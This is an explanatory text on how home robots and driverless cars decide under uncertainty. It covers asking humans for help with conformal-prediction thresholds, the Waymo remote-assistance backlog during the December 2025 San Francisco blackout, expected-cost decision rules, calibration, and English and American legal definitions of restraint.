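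He recommends testing by withdrawing permission at random moments and comparing what the machine does with the plan. If the woman is halfway up for only one twentieth of the lift's duration, there is a 36% chance that none of 20 random tests will fall in that phase, and a 5% chance with 60 tests. Testers would do better to target the short, awkward phases, much as Sun and colleagues simulate more of the moments when a stop is likely to fail.

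A list of planned exits doesn't help if the machine misreads its situation. Cruise had such a list, and its software chose the wrong entry. Exponent (2026) advises robot makers to learn from the car industry, which now examines how systems respond to uncertainty as well as to faults. In practice, the list also needs an entry for when the machine cannot tell where in the plan it is. In that case, a car that has just hit someone should stay where it is. For the robot with the woman halfway out of her chair, staying still could be the worst choice, and lowering her slowly is probably better, even if the software has lost track of her feet.

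## Asking a person to decide

A machine that cannot tell which response is right may be able to ask someone who can. It measures how unsure it is, stops or continues on a course that is safe for the moment, sends a question, and acts on the reply. The question can go to the person in danger, to a relative, or to an operator in an office who can see the machine's camera feed.

Asking takes time, and an answer is worth waiting for only if it could change what the machine does. The woman walking toward the basement reaches the top step in five seconds. The robot has time to ask her "Are you looking for the bathroom?" but not to wait for her daughter to find her phone. People also tire of a robot that asks too often, so its designer needs a rule for when to ask.

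Language models are often confident and wrong, so if the software asks a person whenever its confidence falls below, say, 80%, the designer cannot know how many mistakes will get through. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for finding a threshold with a known error rate.

### Setting the threshold on test cases

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, applied the method to robots that take spoken or written instructions. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The researchers prepare the robot as follows:

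1. They collect test cases, 400 in their experiments. For each one, a language model proposes four possible next actions, and the researchers add a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The model gives every option a score between 0 and 1, and a person marks the right one.
3. The researchers look at the scores that the right options received and choose a threshold that most of them reach.

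In a new situation, the robot scores the options again and keeps every one that reaches the threshold. If only one option remains, the robot acts on it. If several remain, it asks a person to choose among them.

Suppose a designer has 99 test cases and wants the robot to keep the right option at least 85% of the time. She sorts the 99 scores of the right options from lowest to highest and takes the 15th as her threshold. (With N test cases and a permitted error rate ε, she takes the score in place (N + 1) × ε, rounded down.) If that score is 0.20, the robot behaves like this:

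| On the counter | Scores | Options kept | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plastic bowl | Plastic 0.93, all others below 0.05 | Plastic | Heats the plastic bowl |
| A plastic and a metal bowl | Plastic 0.52, metal 0.41 | Plastic, metal | Asks which one |
| The same two bowls, badly lit | Metal 0.85, plastic 0.12 | Metal | Heats the metal bowl without asking |

The method works because a new case of the same kind as the 99 test cases is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places when they are all sorted by the score of the right option. The robot drops the right option only if the new case lands among the lowest 15, which happens 15% of the time.

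This argument holds even if the scores are inaccurate. A worse model gives the right options lower scores, which lowers the threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their language model with GPT-3.5, the share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the share of cases in which the robot needed help rose from 67% to 86%.

### What the guarantee covers

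The robot is guaranteed to do the right thing in at least 85% of new cases, either alone or after asking a person. The remaining cases include confident mistakes, like the metal bowl in the last row, where the robot doesn't ask.

The guarantee holds only if new cases resemble the test cases. If the woman's dementia gets worse after the designer sets the threshold, or the robot moves to a darker house, the 85% no longer applies, and the method does not detect this. A robot's own actions also change the situations it meets next. Ren and colleagues deal with this by treating each whole task as one test case and using the lowest score in it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, still describes the assumption as less plausible when decisions follow one another.

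The person also has to answer correctly, and the robot has to be able to do what the answer requires. In tests in an office kitchen, a mobile robot ended up with a correct plan 87% of the time, against a target of 85%, but completed only 76% of the tasks because its arm sometimes failed.

For safety, the biggest limitation is that the 85% is an average over all cases. If one case in 100 involves danger, a robot could get every dangerous case wrong and still be right 99% of the time. The designer can set a separate threshold using only dangerous cases, but to promise an error rate of 1% she needs at least 99 of them. With fewer, the robot has to keep every option and always ask. For falls on stairs, most of those cases would have to come from simulation.

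The robots asked often. One arm sorted toy food according to someone's partly unstated preferences, with a target of completing 75% of trials. It completed 74%, but asked for help in 58% of the steps and 92% of the trials. Without help it completed only 38%. In the kitchen, the robot asked in 67% of cases. The researchers deliberately made many of the instructions ambiguous and used language models from 2023, so a current robot doing ordinary chores would probably ask less.

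### Asking less often, and for the right kind of help

Later work has tried to make machines ask a person less often without giving up the guarantee. *CoFineLLM* (2025) describes a way to retrain the language model so that fewer options pass the threshold. The designer then sets the threshold as before.

A question doesn't help if the robot cannot carry out any of the answers. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) therefore let the robot ask for two kinds of help. Its software proposes ten movements and predicts the outcome of each. A second model then judges which outcomes fit the instruction, and can also choose "none of the above". If several options remain, the robot asks a question. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take over the controls and show it the movement.

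When the robot had to put a cup into one of two bins, the researchers' method needed human help in 6% of steps. People helped in 10% of steps when a person watched throughout and stepped in at will, and in 16% when the robot called for help whenever several versions of its control software disagreed. The researchers counted a spoken question as a single step, which favors their method, since someone who has to stop cooking to answer loses more than a fraction of a second. They also found that making the judging model reason step by step before scoring the options often made the robot treat nearly everything as ambiguous, and in some tests it asked almost every time.

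Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, set the threshold by counting failed tasks instead of wrong options. At every step their software estimates how far the robot's planned movement is from what an expert would do, and the robot asks a person for help if the estimate exceeds the threshold. The researchers run the robot through a set of test tasks with each candidate threshold. They discard every threshold at which the robot might fail too often, and from the rest they choose the one at which it asks least.

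If the designer accepts failure in 10% of tasks and wants 95% confidence from 100 test tasks, a single limit passes the test only if at most four tasks fail. If she compares ten limits, each may have at most two failures, because trying more limits makes it more likely that one passes by luck. In simulations with three robot models, asking raised the success rate by 9 to 11 percentage points on average. The calculation assumes that an expert's correct movement replaces the robot's as soon as it asks, with no allowance for an expert who is slow, mistaken or busy with another robot.

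### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark at major junctions. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

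Some cars, however, asked a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited at the junction for the answer. Waymo (2026) later told the state regulator that the first signals went dark at noon and that its cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 3 p.m. the company began bringing cars back to the depot because of power cuts at its own facilities. At about 5 p.m. the requests rose far above their usual number and the replies slowed. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and stepped up its efforts to park the cars or bring them back.

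Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The car drove on by itself after more than 96% of these stops, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo at first refused to give the regulator the number, citing trade secrets.

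*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents with driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the Saturday before. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Both the cars and the dispatchers thus had trouble reaching the people who could have moved the cars. The agency warns that it cannot separate the effects of the cars from those of the blackout in its records, and that staff probably left many incidents unreported.

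Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was young and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. Staff now receive an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase, and they can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. That one decision replaces hundreds of separate requests, but it could be wrong for a particular junction, such as one where a police officer is directing traffic.

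### Why the requests piled up

An invented example shows how quickly such a backlog can form. A company has 10,000 cars, and on an ordinary day each asks for help about once every eight hours, or about 20 requests a minute in total. Thirty operators who take 20 seconds per request can answer 90 a minute, so they are idle most of the time. If a blackout makes every car ask five times as often, about 100 requests arrive each minute and the backlog grows by about 10 a minute. After half an hour, about 300 cars are waiting, and a new request has to wait about 3.3 minutes (300 ÷ 90).

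| Change | Answers per minute | Backlog after half an hour | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 300 | 3 min 20 s |
| 120 requests a minute | 90 | 900 | 10 min |
| Each answer takes 30 seconds | 60 | 1,200 | 20 min |
| Four more operators | 102 | No lasting backlog | Seconds |
| Half as many requests | 90 | None | Seconds |

A small change in the rate of requests or answers greatly changes how fast the queue grows, because the queue grows only by the difference between the two. In a smaller fleet the queue would level off sooner, since a waiting car does not send another request, but by then much of the fleet would be stopped in the road.

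On ordinary days, cars request help for unrelated reasons, such as an odd roadworks sign or a fallen branch. The total number of requests hardly varies, so it would almost never rise from 20 a minute to 90 by chance. A blackout makes every car unsure for the same reason at the same time. An operator who plans staffing from ordinary days will therefore have far too few people during a blackout.

The order in which assistants answer requests also matters. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some of the stalled cars were blocking others. An assistant who clears a boxed-in car to proceed has wasted 20 seconds because the car still can't move, so it may be better to free the car at the front first. Smith suspects that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a shortage of staff alone, though he says this is speculation.

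Smith mainly criticizes what the cars do while they wait. SAE's level 4 is for vehicles that need no human to take over. If a car simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not, he says, it arguably belongs at level 3. He wants the definition of the minimal risk condition to set a minimum standard, so that a car can't meet it by stopping just anywhere.

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) quotes Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who wants regulators to control how companies use remote assistance. The safety researcher Philip Koopman said of the outage, "If this had been an earthquake, it would have been a problem." Reuters reported that he and Cummings also want extra permits for fleets above a certain size.

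### What regulators did in 2026

New rules from California's Department of Motor Vehicles require companies to answer emergency workers' hotline calls within 30 seconds. They also let local officials order driverless cars out of an emergency area, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

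A state law signed on 30 September deals with the queue of requests. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), requires companies to have enough communications capacity for the maximum number of simultaneous remote sessions and enough staff to respond immediately to every request. In a fleet-wide failure, companies must also tell local authorities where their cars are. The law applies from 1 July 2028.

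It has two weak points. The company calculates the maximum number itself, and will get a low one if it plans for ordinary days. The duty to respond immediately also lapses when a wider telecommunications failure cuts off the cars, which is quite likely in the earthquake Koopman has in mind.

San Francisco had also asked the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, to require companies to have emergency plans that grow with fleet size and to test them with the city. The commission's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated 4 September, covers exemptions, permits and airports instead. The proceeding is still open.

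### When asking works

Asking a person works if the machine can safely wait for the answer. A home robot holding a laundry basket can wait for minutes, but a taxi in a junction cannot. Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Knowing Their Limits* points out that a humanoid may not even be able to return to its normal standing posture if people surround it or the floor is slippery. The institute's monitor, which estimates whether a humanoid could still stop safely, can alert a human operator before the robot gets into such a position. A car could likewise ask for help a block before the dark junction, while it can still pull in to the kerb.

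The connection to the person can also fail, so the designer has to decide in advance what the machine does if no reply comes. The robot dog that asks "Are you okay?" raises the alarm after a minute without an answer. A taxi at a dark traffic signal could cross as at a four-way stop, or turn off the road and park, but it should not wait indefinitely.

Finally, remote operators can keep up only if few machines are unsure at once, or if the company has enough staff for the days when many are. Household robots will face blackouts too. A storm that cuts the power to a town would leave thousands of them unsure in the dark, just when their owners are most likely to fall. Robots that ask the person in the room have an advantage over taxis because they need neither a remote operator nor a network connection. But if the woman at the basement door thinks it leads to the bathroom, she may confidently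 give the wrong answer.

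## Choosing a response from the estimated chance of danger

A robot that gets no answer, or an answer it can't rely on, still has to do something. One way to choose is to assign each response two losses, which measure how bad the outcome would be if the danger is real and if it is not. Each loss is multiplied by the probability of that case, and the two results are added to give the expected loss. The robot then takes the response with the lowest expected loss.

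### The expected-cost rule

Let p be the estimated chance that the woman walking toward the basement stairs is about to fall. Then:

expected cost = p × (cost if the danger is real) + (1 − p) × (cost if it is not)

The table uses invented penalties, on a scale where doing nothing in a real emergency scores 100. A warning in a real emergency scores 60 because it often fails. If she only wanted her coat, standing in the way scores 8 and gripping her scores 60.

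| Response | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it is not | Expected cost at p = 0.10 | Cheapest when p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | below 0.024 |
| Speak a warning | 60 | 1 | 6.9 | 0.024 to 0.12 |
| Stand in the way and call a carer | 10 | 8 | 8.2 | 0.12 to 0.91 |
| Hold her | 5 | 60 | 54.5 | above 0.91 |

The threshold between a milder response and a stronger one is

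threshold = extra cost if there is no danger ÷ (extra cost if there is no danger + saving if there is)

Compared with doing nothing, a warning adds 1 to the cost when she is safe and reduces it by 40 when she is not, so the threshold for warning is 1 ÷ 41, or about 0.024. The thresholds depend only on the ratios between the costs, so multiplying every number in the table by ten would not change them.

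At p = 0.13 the robot should stand in her way although she is probably safe, because doing so unnecessarily causes little loss. Holding her is best only when p is above 0.91, because the loss is just 5 lower than for standing in the way if there is danger, and 52 higher if there is none. If the loss from wrongly holding her is 600 instead of 60, the threshold rises above 0.99.

Whether force is the best choice also depends on what else the robot can do. If it is on the wrong side of the hallway and cannot reach the doorway, it can only warn her or hold her, and with the original costs, holding her is best when the chance of danger is above 0.52. A designer who wants a robot to use force rarely should therefore make sure that it can nearly always do something milder.

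Software has used rules of this kind for decades. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz) described an office scheduling assistant, part of a line of work in which programs use thresholds to decide whether to act, ask or leave the user alone. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applied such a rule to robots that take instructions in words. Before the robot acts, a language model estimates the chances that an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about an unsafe one, 1 for asking about a clear one and 4 for refusing a clear one. If the only doubt is whether the instruction is clear or unsafe, the robot carries it out when it is more than 95% likely to be clear, refuses when it is more than 60% likely to be unsafe, and otherwise asks.

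Raising the penalty for an unsafe act from 20 to 100 moves the first threshold to 99% and leaves the second unchanged, so the machine asks more questions but doesn't refuse more often. On household instructions, CATWAY's average penalty was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for three simpler methods. One of those methods was a prompt that stated the penalties and asked the model to minimise them, which suggests that it is better to do the arithmetic outside the language model. CATWAY carried out none of 142 unsafe instructions, though the true rate could be as high as 2%. The test used written instructions and small models, and no robot carried out the instructions.

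### A second look

At p = 0.10, a warning has the lowest expected loss. Suppose the robot can take a second look before responding, for example by turning a better camera toward her, and that this look is right 90% of the time whether or not she is in danger. In 1,000 such moments, she is in danger in 100, and the look detects 90 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 90 of the 900 safe moments. If the look indicates danger, the chance that she is in danger rises to 90 in 180, or 0.50. If it indicates safety, the chance falls to 10 in 820, or 0.012.

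If the look is alarming, the chance of danger is 0.50 and the robot should stand in the way, with an expected loss of 9. Otherwise the chance is 0.012 and it should do nothing, with an expected loss of 1.2. An alarming look comes up 18% of the time, so the average loss is 0.18 × 9 + 0.82 × 1.2, or about 2.6. Warning without looking first had an expected loss of 6.9, so the look is worth taking if it adds a loss of less than 4.3.

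Looking does not help if neither result would change the response. With these figures, that happens when p is below about 0.003 or above 0.989. Doctors face the same choice between leaving a patient alone, testing, and treating at once. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for this choice, one for testing and one for treating without a test. Both depend on the test's risks as well as its accuracy.

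Looking has risks for a robot too. If the woman reaches the top step before the robot finishes its second look, the expected cost goes back to 10, which is worse than warning her at once. A robot that rolls up to her to see her face may trip her. *When Information is Worth the Risk* (2026), a paper on robots exploring dangerous places, adds that a robot lost while gathering information cannot gather any more.

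The 90% must also come from new evidence. A second picture from the same camera in the same dark hallway will probably repeat any mistake in the first, making the robot more confident without giving it better information.

### Why buying time is worth so much

In the first table, a warning's value comes only from how often it turns her back. If the robot's words instead only make her pause for the two seconds that the second look takes, and speaking costs 1, the expected cost is 1 + 2.6, or 3.6. Compared with doing nothing, the warning saves 6.4 by gaining time, whereas it saved 3.1 by turning her back.

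Other mild responses, such as a car braking gently for a possible obstacle, gain time in the same way. A rule that compares only the immediate consequences of each response leaves out this benefit and will tend to trigger strong responses too early.

According to Derner, asking a question is best when the penalty for asking plus the expected penalty for the decision made after the answer is lower than the penalty for the best immediate act. CATWAY uses a fixed penalty for asking, but Derner also tested a version that estimates this penalty from what happens after the reply.

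Some planners treat gathering information as a separate task. In *Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026), a robot that is too unsure of its own state to guarantee safety must first reduce that uncertainty.

### When one act cannot be undone

Waiting for information is worth more when one of the options is permanent. Suppose a home robot finds loose pills on the kitchen counter an hour before a grandchild arrives. They may be a dangerous leftover or the woman's heart medicine, and the chances are even. The costs are again invented:

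- Leaving the pills there costs 80 if they are dangerous and 0 if not, or 40 on average.
- Flushing them away costs 0 if they are dangerous and 50 if not, or 25 on average.
- Putting them on a high shelf and asking her daughter that evening costs 3, because a dose may be late. The robot then does the right thing.

If the robot had to decide now, it should flush them, but waiting is better by 22. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, developed this idea for decisions about land, and Claude Henry did so independently the same year. In the standard example, someone can clear a forest for farming now or keep it for a while and learn what it is worth. Clearing it now gives up the chance to use that knowledge. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines the value of waiting as the gain over the better of the two immediate decisions.

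Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short proof that information of this kind never has a negative value. In terms of costs:

option value = lowest average cost when choosing now − average of the lowest costs when choosing after learning

For the pills this is 25 − 0 = 25, or 22 after subtracting 3 for the delay. Before that subtraction, the value cannot be negative, because one can always ignore new information and choose as before. If the daughter does not recognise the pills either, the robot has learned nothing and lost 3 by waiting. People seem to follow this logic to some extent. In an experiment by Rauchs and Willinger (1996), reported in *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect*, participants who expected more information later made less irreversible choices at first.

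The planner in *Trustworthy agentic lunar robotics* (2026) requires the robot to check its assumptions with its sensors before any irreversible action. The robot may take reversible actions without checking, because a mistake there only wastes time. In 27 runs, a stricter rule also required checks before reversible actions. The robot made the same seven checks before irreversible actions under both rules, so the stricter rule added no safety, but it raised the median number of physical actions per run from 24 to 32.

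Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD makes this point about global warming, which continues while governments study it. In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein distinguishes "wait and learn" from "act, then learn." A robot that rolls into the doorway to prevent a fall down the basement stairs can roll out again, but a fall that breaks a hip does permanent harm. In this case, keeping options open is a reason for the robot to step in early with an action it can undo.

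Sunstein also points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. A woman who misses her bus because a robot stood in the doorway cannot go back and catch it. Someone therefore has to decide which losses count as lasting.

### When the estimate is wrong

The rule's choices depend on how accurate p is. An estimate is calibrated if the danger is real in about 10% of the cases to which the software gives 0.10, and likewise for other values. Suppose the robot's software puts the danger at 0.95 when the true probability is 0.70. The robot then holds the woman, at a true expected cost of 21.5, when standing in the way would have had an expected cost of 9.4.

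Serfling, Doll and Radkhah-Lens (2026) tested how miscalibration affects a simulated robot in a corridor full of pedestrians in *Chance-Constrained MPPI under State and Dynamic Object Prediction Uncertainty*. They set the software's uncertainty about the robot's position and the pedestrians' future movements too low or too high. In the table, "too close" means within 0.8 metres of a person, which the researchers counted as a collision.

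| Software's stated uncertainty, densest crowd | Predicted risk | Time too close | Trips completed | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too small for both | 0.09% | 4.8% | 88% | 0.80 m/s |
| Too large for people, too small for its own position | 1.59% | 4.1% | 95% | 0.72 m/s |
| Too large for both | 0.76% | 4.8% | 67% | 0.80 m/s |

Exaggerating the uncertainty about people made the robot slower and more successful. Exaggerating both kinds of uncertainty made it faster again and much less successful. In all these settings, the robot predicted much less risk than it ran. Serfling and colleagues use the term probability dilution for the way calculated risk can fall as uncertainty grows. If a person is somewhere within one square metre and the robot's path covers half of it, the chance of a collision is 50%. If the person could be anywhere within ten square metres, the same path carries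 a calculated chance of 5%, so the robot rates its path as safer because it knows less about where the person is. A home robot that has lost track of the woman should not conclude that she is probably not on the stairs.

Cars have a similar problem at the low end of the scale. *CoSel* (2026) compares a driving system's predictions with what would have happened on simulated test drives. When the system predicted a collision risk of 0.35, the actual risk was 0.24, a fairly harmless overestimate. But when the car used only its own sensors, 7.1% of the paths the system rated as having zero risk led to a collision. That is three times the level at which a warning becomes worthwhile in the stairs example. Adding data from roadside sensors cut the figure to 2.9%. A designer could instead relabel every zero as 0.07 to match the observed collision rate, but the car would then be cautious almost everywhere.

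Calibration is harder with language models because many do not provide the probabilities behind their answers. A common substitute is to ask the same question ten times and count the answers, but the ten are often identical. With Derner's penalties for wrong responses, ten answers of "clear" justify acting only if the software assigns each of the other three possibilities a probability below 3.6%, and the ten answers alone cannot establish whether it should. For two of the six model setups, a version that relied only on the count never carried out a clear instruction. Derner combined the count with the model's separate ratings of ambiguity, feasibility and risk, using 432 labelled household instructions. This method avoided the failure in two new settings and on an outside test, though it beat the simpler methods less often in those tests than in the home.

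### Dangers too rare to count

Checking calibration requires cases in which the danger was real, and for one staircase there are very few. Suppose a manufacturer follows 100 homes for a year, each with ten trips a day past the basement door, and records three falls in 365,000 trips. The true average across these homes could plausibly be between 0.6 and 8.8 falls a year, a fourteenfold range. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) notes, for driverless cars, that this range widens as the event becomes rarer.

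Extreme thresholds are the hardest to check. If a robot may hold someone only when it estimates the chance of danger to be above 0.99, a tester needs about 300 such cases, with real danger in every one, to be 95% confident that the danger is real at least 99% of the time. A single mistake would raise the number needed.

*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) recommends supplementing the few real crashes with near misses and simulated crashes. A home robot could learn from stumbles, which are much more common than falls. The designer has to assume how many stumbles occur for each fall, and that ratio may differ between a carpeted step and a concrete one. The paper also proposes using a model's estimates of crash probability to choose near misses, which would leave out dangers the model does not recognise.

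### Costs that someone must set

No measurement will show that wrongly holding a person is 60 times as bad as needlessly warning her. Derner describes his costs as a preference, not an estimate, and leaves the robot's operator to set them. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) similarly lets the designer assign a severity to each type of collision, such as frontal or side. Some people reject such weightings because they think liberty can't be given a numerical value.

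Many planners reject any movement whose estimated chance of collision exceeds a limit. Choosing that limit implies a judgement about how bad a collision is compared with needless caution, even if the person choosing it never put numbers on either. By the threshold formula, a limit of 5% treats a collision as 19 times as bad as needless caution.

Small disagreements about how bad each mistake is matter little, even when they change the best response. If the woman's daughter rates the harm of needlessly standing in the way at 6 instead of 8, the best response at p = 0.10 changes from a warning to standing in the way. But near a threshold the two responses have almost the same expected harm (here 6.9 for the warning and 6.4 for standing in the way), so choosing the wrong one makes little difference. The rating for wrongly holding her matters more, because the choice between 60 and 600 determines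 whether the robot will ever hold anyone. The woman herself is the obvious person to ask for that rating, preferably while she is well. The rating for a needless warning should cover both the moment's annoyance and her reduced attention to the next warning.

### Flickering near a threshold

A robot that recalculates ten times a second may estimate the chance of danger as 0.11, 0.13, 0.12 and then 0.14. With a threshold of 0.12, it would roll into the doorway and out again while the woman tried to walk past, which is more dangerous than keeping to either response. Howard (2025), in *The Irrational Machine*, describes the same fault in robots choosing between two equally good routes, where even a rounding error can reverse the first step. He suggests committing briefly to each choice, switching only when the new option is better by some margin, and smoothing the estimates over time.

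Run-time safety monitors, which watch a robot's main software and override it when necessary, use similar remedies. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, explain that monitors which correct every command can switch on and off rapidly near the edge of the safe region, making the movement jerky and wearing out the motors. Their monitor, built for a delivery robot that must stay within a metre of its path, lets a learned program steer as long as a simpler, proven program could still bring the robot back from its next predicted position. Otherwise the proven program takes over, and it returns control only when the robot is well inside the safe region. The check takes 0.028 milliseconds on average. *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026)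 uses a short delay after each switch to prevent rapid switching.

In the hallway, the robot could move into the doorway when p rises above 0.12 and leave only when p falls below 0.09. Between those values, it sometimes stands in the doorway when a warning would be slightly better, which adds less than 2 to the cost. It makes sense to lower the threshold for leaving rather than raise the one for entering, because a robot that enters late may not get there in time. Smoothing delays both entering and leaving, since averaging the last second of estimates uses up part of the five seconds available.

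Howard also describes robots that keep recalculating and never move, because at each step waiting a little longer looks slightly better than acting. A designer can prevent this with a default, such as speaking the warning if the estimate has not settled by the time the woman is two metres from the top step.

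## What makes an action restraint or confinement

The expected-cost rule assigned a penalty of 8 to standing in the woman's way and 60 to holding her, if she was safe all along. These penalties are justified only if blocking and holding differ enough to be treated differently. One way to distinguish them is to check whether someone can undo the action and whether it injures anybody. These two tests work for easy cases but give odd results for locked doors, so a designer also needs to know whose movement the machine limits and whether the person has a way out.

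### Reversibility and harm

An action is reversible if someone can undo it quickly and the person affected suffers no lasting loss.

| Response | Can someone undo it quickly? | Could it injure her? |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | Yes, and she can ignore it | Rarely, if it startles her on a step |
| Slow or keep distance | Yes | Hardly ever |
| Stop | Usually, but not if the robot falls over | Sometimes, as when a stopped arm goes on clamping a hand |
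| Ask | Yes, apart from the time it took | Only through delay |
| Block | Yes, the robot rolls away | If she trips over it |
| Hold | The grip opens in a second | Bruises, or a fall if she struggles |
| Confine | The lock opens in a second | Often not at all |

On these tests, locking the woman in her bedroom looks milder than a stop that goes wrong, because the door can be unlocked at once and nobody gets hurt. But if she was locked in for the afternoon, she has still lost that time.

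The phrase "no lasting loss" is meant to cover this, but every response takes some time, so somebody has to decide how much time counts as a lasting loss. Delays that are trivial and fully reversible on their own also add up. If the robot holds her up for two minutes on each of ten trips past the basement door, she loses 20 minutes a day, or about 122 hours a year.

The harm test has a similar gap. Suppose the robot locks her bedroom from nine at night until seven in the morning. She has a toilet, water and heating, and she sleeps until eight. ISO 12100 counts only injury and damage to health as harm, so by its definition she was not harmed. Although she never tried the door, she could not have left during those ten hours, even in a fire. Most people would object if a hotel did this to them, even if they only learned of it at checkout.

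The test also wrongly counts some actions as restraint. A robot that shouts "Careful!" and makes a person fall has hurt them badly but has not restrained them.

### Whose movement, and whether there is a way out

Blocking, holding and locking limit the person's movement, while slowing, stopping and keeping distance limit the machine's. Warning and asking don't limit anyone's movement. Factories can accept so many needless stops because when an arm halts for a worker who was never in danger, she can still walk wherever she likes.

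Whether the person has a way out depends on the building and on her strength. Suppose a 150-kilogram home robot, the weight in ISO's example, stops in the only doorway of the bathroom while the woman is inside. If its brakes are locked and its rubber wheels grip the floor with a friction coefficient of 0.5, sliding it takes a push of 150 × 9.8 × 0.5, or 735 newtons, about the weight of a 75-kilogram man. If the wheels roll freely, with a resistance of about 2% of the robot's weight, she needs only 30 newtons. A frail person might manage 100 newtons, enough to move the robot only if its brakes are released.

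A designer who wants a robot to block without confining could let its wheels give way to a steady push, but the robot would then no longer stop a woman determined to go down to the basement.

ISO 13482:2014 classes robots that are fastened to their users as "restraint type", even if they do not restrict movement. An exoskeleton that follows its wearer's legs well is "restraint type", although it lets her do more than she could without it. A powered walking aid is "restraint-free", because the user can take hold of it and let go.

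The 2024 ISO draft defines a low-power wearable robot as one "that a user can overpower", but it doesn't specify which user. A fit young man might straighten his knee with roughly 200 newton-metres of torque, and a frail 85-year-old woman with roughly 50. A knee motor that can resist with 60 newton-metres would therefore be low-power for him but could restrain her.

### Restraint in English and American rules

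The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* governs the care of people in England and Wales who cannot make a particular decision for themselves. Under section 6, a carer restrains such a person, whom the Act calls P, by using or threatening force "to secure the doing of an act which P resists", or by restricting P's "liberty of movement, whether or not P resists".

The second way does not require force, contact or an objection from the person. The official notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* give pulling someone away from the road, putting a seat belt on someone and sedating someone for treatment as examples of restraint. If a carer parked a robot in the basement doorway to keep the woman from the stairs, that would probably count as restraint even if she walked away without objecting. English law uses the same term for blocking someone's way and holding them.

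The Act allows a carer to restrain P if he reasonably believes that it is necessary to prevent harm to P, and if the restraint is proportionate to both the likelihood and the seriousness of that harm. Risk in ISO 12100 has the same two elements, and the expected-cost rule also combines them. The notes add that the carer must use the minimum restraint and reduce it if the risk falls. A machine that held someone under these conditions would have to keep estimating the danger while it held her, and loosen its grip as the estimate dropped.

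The condition of necessity is stricter than the expected-cost rule. At a 95% chance of danger, with the invented penalties from the stairs example, holding her has an expected cost of 7.75 and standing in the way 9.9, so holding her is better under the rule by about 2. But a carer would struggle to call gripping her necessary if standing in the doorway would have protected her almost as well.

eCFR's *Condition of participation* is a federal rule for American hospitals that take part in Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. It defines a restraint as any method, device or equipment that "immobilizes or reduces the ability of a patient to move" the arms, legs, body or head freely, and it also counts some drugs. It excludes methods that keep a patient from falling out of bed or let the patient take part in activities without the risk of physical harm. A robot in a doorway leaves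 the woman's limbs free, so it probably isn't a restraint in an American hospital, although it probably is one in an English care home.

The hospital rule defines seclusion as the "involuntary confinement of a patient alone" in a room or area that the patient is "physically prevented from leaving". Hospitals may use it only for violent or self-destructive behaviour. Locking a peaceful, confused woman in her room to keep her off the stairs, even briefly, would therefore almost certainly break the rule.

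The rule also limits any action that counts as restraint or seclusion. Staff may restrain or seclude a patient only after finding milder measures ineffective, and they must use the least restrictive method that works. For violent or self-destructive behaviour, each order lasts at most four hours for an adult, two hours for a child of nine to 17 and one hour for a younger child, and a trained clinician must see the patient within an hour of the start. Nobody may write an order in advance for use "as needed". A threshold for gripping people that a programmer sets in a robot months ahead looks much like such an order.

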